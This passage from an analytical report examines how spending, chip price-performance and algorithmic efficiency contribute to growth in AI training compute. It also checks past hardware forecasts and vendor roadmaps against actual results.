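In the first year, almost all the growth came from selling more chips. In the second, buyers switched to Blackwell and newer TPUs, and most of the growth came from better chips. Over both years, the two sources contributed about equally, as they did in the supercomputer data. Including the other companies changes the second-year figures only moderately, to 1.2x for units and 2.4x for capacity per chip.

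Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's unit sales from revenue, and this edition uses an H100 price of $25,000 for every quarter. If the real price fell during the period, unit sales grew faster than the table shows. Epoch AI measures capacity by peak 8-bit speed, so the table also leaves out any gain from FP4.

The number of chips at Google was growing quickly again by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that TPU shipments from Google's partner Broadcom rose about 65% between the second and third quarters, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total capacity doubled. Capacity per chip therefore rose about 20% in one quarter.

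### Adding better algorithms

Developers also get more from each operation as algorithms improve. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical training compute by the gain in software efficiency. A common assumption is that better software lets developers train a language model to the same level with a third as much compute each year, which is a 3x gain. Then

3.5 (spending) × 1.4 (FLOP per dollar) × 3 (software) ≈ 15x a year.

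Hardware performance per dollar supplies

ln 1.4 / (ln 3.5 + ln 1.4 + ln 3) = 0.34 / 2.69 ≈ 12.5%,

or one-eighth of the logarithmic growth.

Estimates of software progress vary by task and period. In their 2023 paper on compute efficiency, Pilz and colleagues cite a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5x a year. An earlier study of the same field found that the compute needed fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, a gain of about 1.7x a year.

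Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. These figures imply a gain of 3.2x a year from hardware and software together. If hardware supplied 1.4x, software supplied about 2.3x. This is weak evidence, because it compares a rough minimum cost with a company's claim about its own product.

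| Software gain per year | Effective compute per year | Hardware's share | Spending's share | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 8x | 16% | 59% | 25% |
| 2.5x | 12x | 13% | 50% | 37% |
| 3x | 15x | 12.5% | 47% | 41% |
| 5x | 25x | 11% | 39% | 50% |
| 10x | 49x | 9% | 32% | 59% |

Hardware's share of the growth in effective compute stays between 9% and 16%, even though the software estimates differ almost sixfold. Changing the hardware estimate affects the share about as much. If effective compute grows 15x a year, hardware's share is 10% if hardware improves 1.3x a year and 15% if it improves 1.5x.

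### Problems with dividing the credit

These shares are calculated as if spending, hardware and software were independent, but cheaper computation may increase spending. If every 1.4x gain in FLOP per dollar also led developers to spend 1.4x as much, better hardware would account for 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96x of the annual growth, and its share of the growth in effective compute would double to 25%.

The sales data suggest that spending can grow in the short run without falling prices. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, spending on NVIDIA's and Google's chips rose 2.5-fold while capacity per dollar hardly changed. Pilz and colleagues, in the supercomputer study, describe a cycle in which investment produces more capable models, which attract users and more investment. Better software could start the same cycle, so the additional spending should not be attributed entirely to hardware.

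Over longer periods, cheaper hardware probably matters more. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost roughly $1 billion at the H100 rental price used earlier ($2.82 an hour at 40% utilization). At the P100's FP16 performance per dollar, which is about 8.7 times lower, the same training would cost nearly $9 billion. A developer willing to spend $1 billion might not have spent $9 billion on the same model.

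Some software gains also depend on the hardware. Suppose new chips run an old algorithm 1.4x as efficiently, while a new algorithm brings a 1.2x gain on old chips and a 3x gain on new ones. The combined gain is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2x, but the split between chips and algorithm depends on which came first. If the chips did, they account for 1.4x and the algorithm for 3x. If the algorithm did, it accounts for 1.2x and the chips for 3.5x. Transformers are a plausible real example, because tensor cores suit them so well.

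Gains from shorter number formats are just as hard to assign to hardware or software. Epoch AI's data on models count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a switch to FP8 looks like cheaper computation. But developers also needed new training methods, which are software, to make FP8 accurate enough. If effective compute grows 15x a year, hardware's share of that growth is 13% using Zheng and colleagues' growth rate for FP16 (1.43x a year) and 19% using their rate for each chip's shortest format (1.69x).

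### If spending stopped rising

With a fixed budget for the largest training run, compute could grow only as fast as FLOP per dollar.

| | Spending grows 3.5x a year | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 4.9x | 1.4x |
| Time for training compute to grow tenfold | 1.4 years | 6.8 years |
| Growth in effective compute | 15x | 4.2x |
| Time for effective compute to grow tenfold | 0.9 years | 1.6 years |

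The last two rows assume that software keeps improving 3x a year. That improvement might slow down too, because researchers need computing capacity to test new algorithms.

Growth in the world's total computing capacity would slow more gradually. If the capacity sold each year had been growing 2.5x annually and spending on chips then went flat, sales of capacity would grow only 1.4x a year. Each year's purchases would still be large compared with the existing stock, so if owners retired no chips, total capacity would grow 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the fourth, before approaching 1.4x. Developers could also keep increasing their largest training runs for a while by moving chips from other work.

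Spending can't grow 3.5x a year for long. At that rate, a $1 billion training run becomes a $150 billion one in four years, and Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies can borrow to cover the difference, but spending growth would then depend on lenders as well as revenue.

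The supply of chips also limits how fast training compute can grow. If the largest training runs grow 5x a year while the world's total computing capacity grows 2.5x, the share of that capacity used by the largest run doubles every year. Starting from 1%, it would reach 100% within seven years.

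## Forecasts and product roadmaps checked against results

Forecasters have predicted improvements in performance per dollar better than they have predicted particular specifications. When one way of making chips faster stopped working, designers usually found another, so the overall trend continued even as forecasts of clock speed or transistor size went wrong.

### The semiconductor industry's own roadmap

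From the late 1990s to 2016, chipmakers published a joint plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), so that their suppliers would know what to prepare for. In the 2001 edition, they projected that the fastest circuits on a processor would run at 6.7 gigahertz in 2007 and almost 29 gigahertz in 2016. Intel's desktop processors ran at about 4 gigahertz in 2016, so the 2016 projection was about seven times too high. Dennard scaling ended sooner than the roadmap's contributors expected.

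Forecasts of gate length, the distance a current crosses inside a transistor, were too optimistic. They projected 25 nanometers for 2007 and 9 for 2016, while Intel's gates measured about 35 and 20. Shorter gates leak more current, so manufacturers packed transistors closer together instead, and transistor counts kept growing.

The roadmap's successor is more cautious. Its 2022 edition, cited in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, projects that a chip's smallest dimensions will level off around 2028.

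### Cotra's 2020 assumptions

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a draft report, often called Bio Anchors, on when AI might match human abilities. She estimated how much computation that would take and when a developer could afford it, which required a forecast of FLOP per dollar. She assumed it would double about every 2.5 years around 2025, or grow 32% a year. As Epoch AI quotes her reasoning, this was slower than the doubling every one to two years under Moore's law but faster than the doubling every three to four years she saw between 2008 and 2018. She also assumed that FLOP per dollar would level off at about a million times its 2020 value.

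Some readers thought 2.5 years was too optimistic, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* took the same view. AI Impacts had reported a slower trend in 2017, a tenfold increase every 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year.

Cotra's figure has held up well. It matches the growth of leading AI supercomputers (32% a year) and is slightly below the 37.5% for NVIDIA's top GPUs in FP16. Her guess lay between a fast trend and a slow one, so the peculiarities of either affected it less.

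Her overall forecast did much worse. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked the inputs of Cotra's model and of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but Crox's figures gave 10.7x. The main error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve 1.3x a year instead of 3x. That accounts for about three-quarters of the miss on a logarithmic scale:

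ln(3 / 1.3) / ln(10.7 / 3.6) ≈ 0.77.

The remaining factor of 1.3 roughly matches the annual growth in training time, which both forecasters left out. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. In 2022, she moved her median date from the 2050s to about 2040, but the hardware assumption needed little correction.

### Epoch AI's limit for GPUs

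In late 2022, Epoch AI tried to predict when GPUs would stop improving. It fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that two features explained almost all the differences in FP32 speed: the process node and the number of cores. The forecast then took three steps:

1. The node keeps shrinking at its past rate until it reaches a physical limit, which can't be below roughly 0.7 nanometers, about the size of a silicon atom.
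2. The number of cores keeps growing until each core has as few transistors as it needs to work well.
3. The model converts the two features into FP32 speed, which stays flat once both have reached their limits.

Epoch AI repeated this forecast 1,000 times with different limits. The median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. In these runs, GPUs plateaued between 2027 and 2035 at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion FP32 operations per second, not counting tensor cores.

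So far, FP32 speed has slowed sooner than the model predicted. The H100's general-purpose cores perform 67 trillion operations per second and the GB300's about 80 trillion, a gain of 6% a year. The slowdown occurred because NVIDIA used its additional transistors mainly for tensor cores and nearby memory, not because of physical limits. The H100 has about 4.7 million transistors per general-purpose core, roughly twice the minimum among the machine-learning GPUs in Epoch AI's data. The model's forecast depended on this number eventually falling.

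The model also uses process node names as measurements of feature size. Its median limit for miniaturization is 1.5 nanometers, and TSMC's A16 node is named for 16 angstroms, or 1.6 nanometers. A16 is therefore close to the limit by name, although the features on its chips are many times larger. Epoch AI defended the choice by showing that node names and the smallest transistor dimension had followed similar trends in the past.

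The accompanying price forecast appears to contain an error. Epoch AI states that GPUs at the limit would deliver 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar over three years. Three years is about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, so one GPU running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²² to 10²³ FLOP in total. At $1,000 per GPU, the correct figure would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

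*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the hardware assumptions for AI 2027, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Dean expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow 2.25x a year through 2027, with chip performance per area of silicon growing 1.35x and production growing 1.65x. He thought packaging and HBM capacity would double every year, but that harder manufacturing would reduce this growth by a factor of 1.2 (2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67).

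| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin's FP16 speed (trillion per second) | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Rubin's arrival | Mass production in late 2026 | First shipments in August 2026 |
| Gain in computing per dollar, 2024 to 2025 | 1.6x | 1.9x |
| Growth in world capacity per year | 2.25x | 2.6x, mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Spending on AI data centers in 2026 | $600 billion | Close to $1 trillion |

The forecasts and results do not measure exactly the same things. Dean's gain per dollar, for instance, uses total cost of ownership, while Epoch AI's 1.9x figure compares chips bought in 2025 with those bought in 2024, using purchase prices.

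Whether Dean's forecast for Rubin was too high or too low depends on the number format. He multiplied the B200's speed by 1.2 for a larger die, 1.7 for a better process node and 1.1 for other improvements. That makes 2.2x, close to the 2.4x he used, but Rubin is only 1.8 times as fast as the B200 in FP16 and 3.9 times as fast in FP8. Dean forecast that Rubin would equal 6 H100s by TPP, the measure he used to compare chips. It equals about 4 if the score uses its FP16 speed and almost 9 if it uses FP8.

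He underestimated total capacity, which had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. He correctly expected growth to slow, but it slowed less than he predicted because companies spent more. He also predicted that the leading AI company would use about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, up from 1.9 in 2025.

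Dean's cost forecast for 2027 looks harder to meet. He expected the cost of owning the equivalent of one H100 to fall from $20,000 in 2026 to $15,000 in 2027. He named HBM as a production bottleneck, but his forecast makes little allowance for the sharp rise in memory prices since he made it.

### A back-test from 2016 to 2025

Epoch AI's two older estimates, doubling times of 2.5 and 2.1 years, can be tested on the nine years between NVIDIA's P100 and GB300. They imply gains in performance per dollar of

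2^(9/2.5) ≈ 12x and 2^(9/2.1) ≈ 20x.

The test is a little too easy, because both estimates used data from the first part of this period. Even so, Epoch AI's later TPP measure gives a gain of 37x. The next table repeats the test with other metrics, starting from the 2017 V100. All measured gains are adjusted for inflation.

| Starting chip | Metric | Measured gain | Doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every 2.1 years |
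|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | FP32, general units | 1.5x | 12x | 20x |
| P100 (2016) | FP16, dense | 24x | 12x | 20x |
| P100 (2016) | TPP | 37x | 12x | 20x |
| V100 (2017) | FP16, dense | about 7x | 9x | 14x |
| V100 (2017) | TPP | about 11x | 9x | 14x |

Switching from TPP to FP16 lowers the gain from 37x to 24x, because TPP reflects the GB300's unusually fast FP4 arithmetic. On a logarithmic scale, the switch removes about two-fifths of the excess over 12x and two-thirds of the excess over 20x.

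Tensor cores more than account for the rest. The V100, which introduced them, came out one year after the P100 and offered about 3.3 times its FP16 performance per dollar, while the trend implied 1.3 to 1.4 times. Measured from the V100, FP16 progress falls short of both forecasts, and TPP progress falls between them.

In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman also treats tensor cores and new number formats as additions to the underlying trend. He estimates that 16-bit speed grows 36% a year without them, which would make chips 16 times as fast after nine years. The GB300 is 132 times as fast as the P100 in dense FP16. Tensor cores, larger packages and higher power would account for the remaining factor of about eight.

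The two old forecasts were therefore roughly right about the performance per dollar AI developers would get, but not by the metric they used. Both were based on FP32 speeds on general-purpose units, where NVIDIA's data-center chips hardly improved per dollar.

### NVIDIA's roadmap

Chip designers know their own plans, so their roadmaps should be more accurate than outsiders' forecasts. NVIDIA has mostly kept to its roadmap dates. The sales figures in the table are Epoch AI's estimates.

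| Generation | Details announced | Promised for | Announced FP4 peak per package (trillion per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | March 2024 | Late 2024 | 20,000, with sparsity | $7.7 billion of sales in the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | March 2025 | Second half of 2025 | 15,000, dense | $9.4 billion of sales in the second quarter of 2025 |
| Rubin | March 2025 | Second half of 2026 | 50,000, with sparsity | First shipments in August 2026 |
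| Rubin Ultra | March 2025 | Second half of 2027 | 100,000 | Not due yet |
| Feynman | March 2025 | 2028 | None given | Not due yet |

A product's shipping date is a poor predictor of when buyers can use it fully. A design flaw delayed Blackwell production by a few months in 2024, and in August 2025 developers were still not training their largest models on GB200 racks.

Specifications have changed more than dates. NVIDIA first announced 13 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for Rubin, later raised the figure, and then cut it to 19.2 in September 2026, which is still almost 50% more than originally planned. NVLink ended up slower than planned.

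NVIDIA also changed how it counts GPUs. In March 2025, it called the Rubin rack NVL144 because it counted each of the two dies in a package as a GPU. It later returned to counting packages and renamed the rack NVL72. Anyone comparing the NVL144 with the Blackwell NVL72 by name would have thought the number of GPUs had doubled.

NVIDIA's headline speeds mix dense and sparse figures. The company compared 3.6 million trillion FP4 operations per second for the Rubin rack with 1.1 million trillion for the GB300 rack, a 3.3-fold gain. The GB300 figure is dense (72 GPUs at 15,000 trillion each), but the Rubin figure counts sparsity. Ibarra and colleagues note that developers did not use an earlier form of sparsity because they had to prune and retrain their models, which Rubin's form does not require.

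Rubin Ultra's announced peak is twice Rubin's, but its package has four dies instead of two, so speed per die would not increase. Performance per dollar would improve only if NVIDIA charged less than twice Rubin's price. Feynman is a bigger change. Ibarra and colleagues expect it to require new kernels and to stack chips in three dimensions, which Epoch AI's 2022 model did not include. If the transition resembles the one from Hopper to Blackwell, Feynman's early results will understate what the hardware can do.

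### Google and AMD

Google announced its Ironwood TPU in April 2025 and released it that November with the promised peak speed and memory capacity. The announcement misleadingly claimed that a full Ironwood system had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, by comparing Ironwood's peak FP8 speed with El Capitan's FP64 speed. The next generation, the TPU 8t and 8i, has taken longer and was still not generally available almost seven months after its announcement.

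AMD's promises for the MI455X, its competitor to Rubin, are harder to check. In 2025, AMD promised 432 gigabytes of memory and 19.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The promised bandwidth is slightly higher than Rubin's final figure. By July 2026, AMD was presenting results for its 72-GPU rack on GPT-OSS 120B, a model that Ibarra and colleagues considered outdated. AMD had also committed to submitting the rack to their InferenceX benchmark.

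### Projections to 2030 and beyond

Most projections extend one of the growth rates measured so far. Small differences in the rate matter more as the horizon gets longer.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Gain, 2025–2030 | Gain, 2025–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent spending trend continues | 1.5x | 7.6x | 58x |
| Long-run FP16 trend continues | 1.4x | 5.4x | 29x |
| Slower long-run trend | 1.3x | 3.7x | 14x |
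| No new formats or compute units (FP16 trend since the V100) | 1.26x | 3.2x | 10x |
| Lasting memory shortage (Matsuoka's scenario) | 1.11x | 1.7x | 2.9x |

Growth of 1.3x a year is a better central guess than 1.5x. The faster rate depends on the switch to Blackwell and on FP4, and number formats have little room left to shrink. More expensive memory could also cause a one-time setback. If GPU prices rose 40% and stayed there, the 5.4x gain by 2030 would fall to 3.9x.

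Competition could instead improve price-performance by lowering NVIDIA's margins. If the company's gross margin fell from 73% to 50%, a chip with the same production cost would sell for 54% of its current price. Performance per dollar would be 1.85 times as high, a one-time gain equivalent to 13% a year over five years.

Kurzweil argued that progress accelerates, which leads to a much more optimistic projection. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* compares accelerating growth with ordinary exponential growth over the seven years to 2030. Computation becomes about 10 times cheaper with exponential growth and about 1,000 times cheaper with accelerating growth. By the end of 2025, steady growth toward 10x would have produced a gain of 2.5x, almost exactly the gain in Epoch AI's sales data, while steady growth toward 1,000x would have produced 15x. Accelerating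 growth would start more slowly than steady growth toward 1,000x, so the data so far don't rule it out, but they don't support it either.

Dean expects a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip output after 2027, from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x. Rising spending would then buy fewer additional chips, and more of the growth in computing capacity would have to come from better chips.

### GATE's ceiling

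For the very long run, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could change the economy, includes a maximum for hardware performance per dollar. The derivation assumes that energy is the only cost that can't be removed:

1. Conventional chips reach the physical limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, about 5 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule.
2. Electricity falls from $0.10 to $0.01 per kilowatt-hour, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules.
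3. Multiplying the two gives 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which the paper rounds to 10²⁴.
4. Spreading this over ten years of use gives 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar.

The starting point is an H100 at $40,000, which can do about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar at its peak. The ceiling is therefore 100,000 times higher. Growth of 1.4x a year would reach it in 34 years, but in *GATE* the growth rate falls as hardware approaches the limit:

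growth rate = unconstrained rate × (log maximum − log current) / (log maximum − log starting level)

Hardware improves at half the unconstrained rate when it is halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, a gain of about 316x. The model's initial growth rate of 27.5% a year, compounded continuously, corresponds to a doubling time of 2.5 years. The limit has little effect on forecasts to 2030. If the unconstrained rate stayed constant, performance per dollar would rise 3.7-fold in the first five years, compared with 4.0-fold without a limit.

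The ceiling mixes number formats, since the starting point counts 16-bit operations and the limit counts 4-bit ones. In 16-bit arithmetic, the limit would be about 10²² FLOP per year per dollar. If electricity also stayed at $0.10, it would be about 10²¹, the bottom of the range that *GATE* allows (10²¹ to 10²⁵). Even reaching 10²¹ would require the chip to cost almost nothing compared with its electricity. At current prices, the chip accounts for about nine-tenths of the combined cost of chip and electricity.
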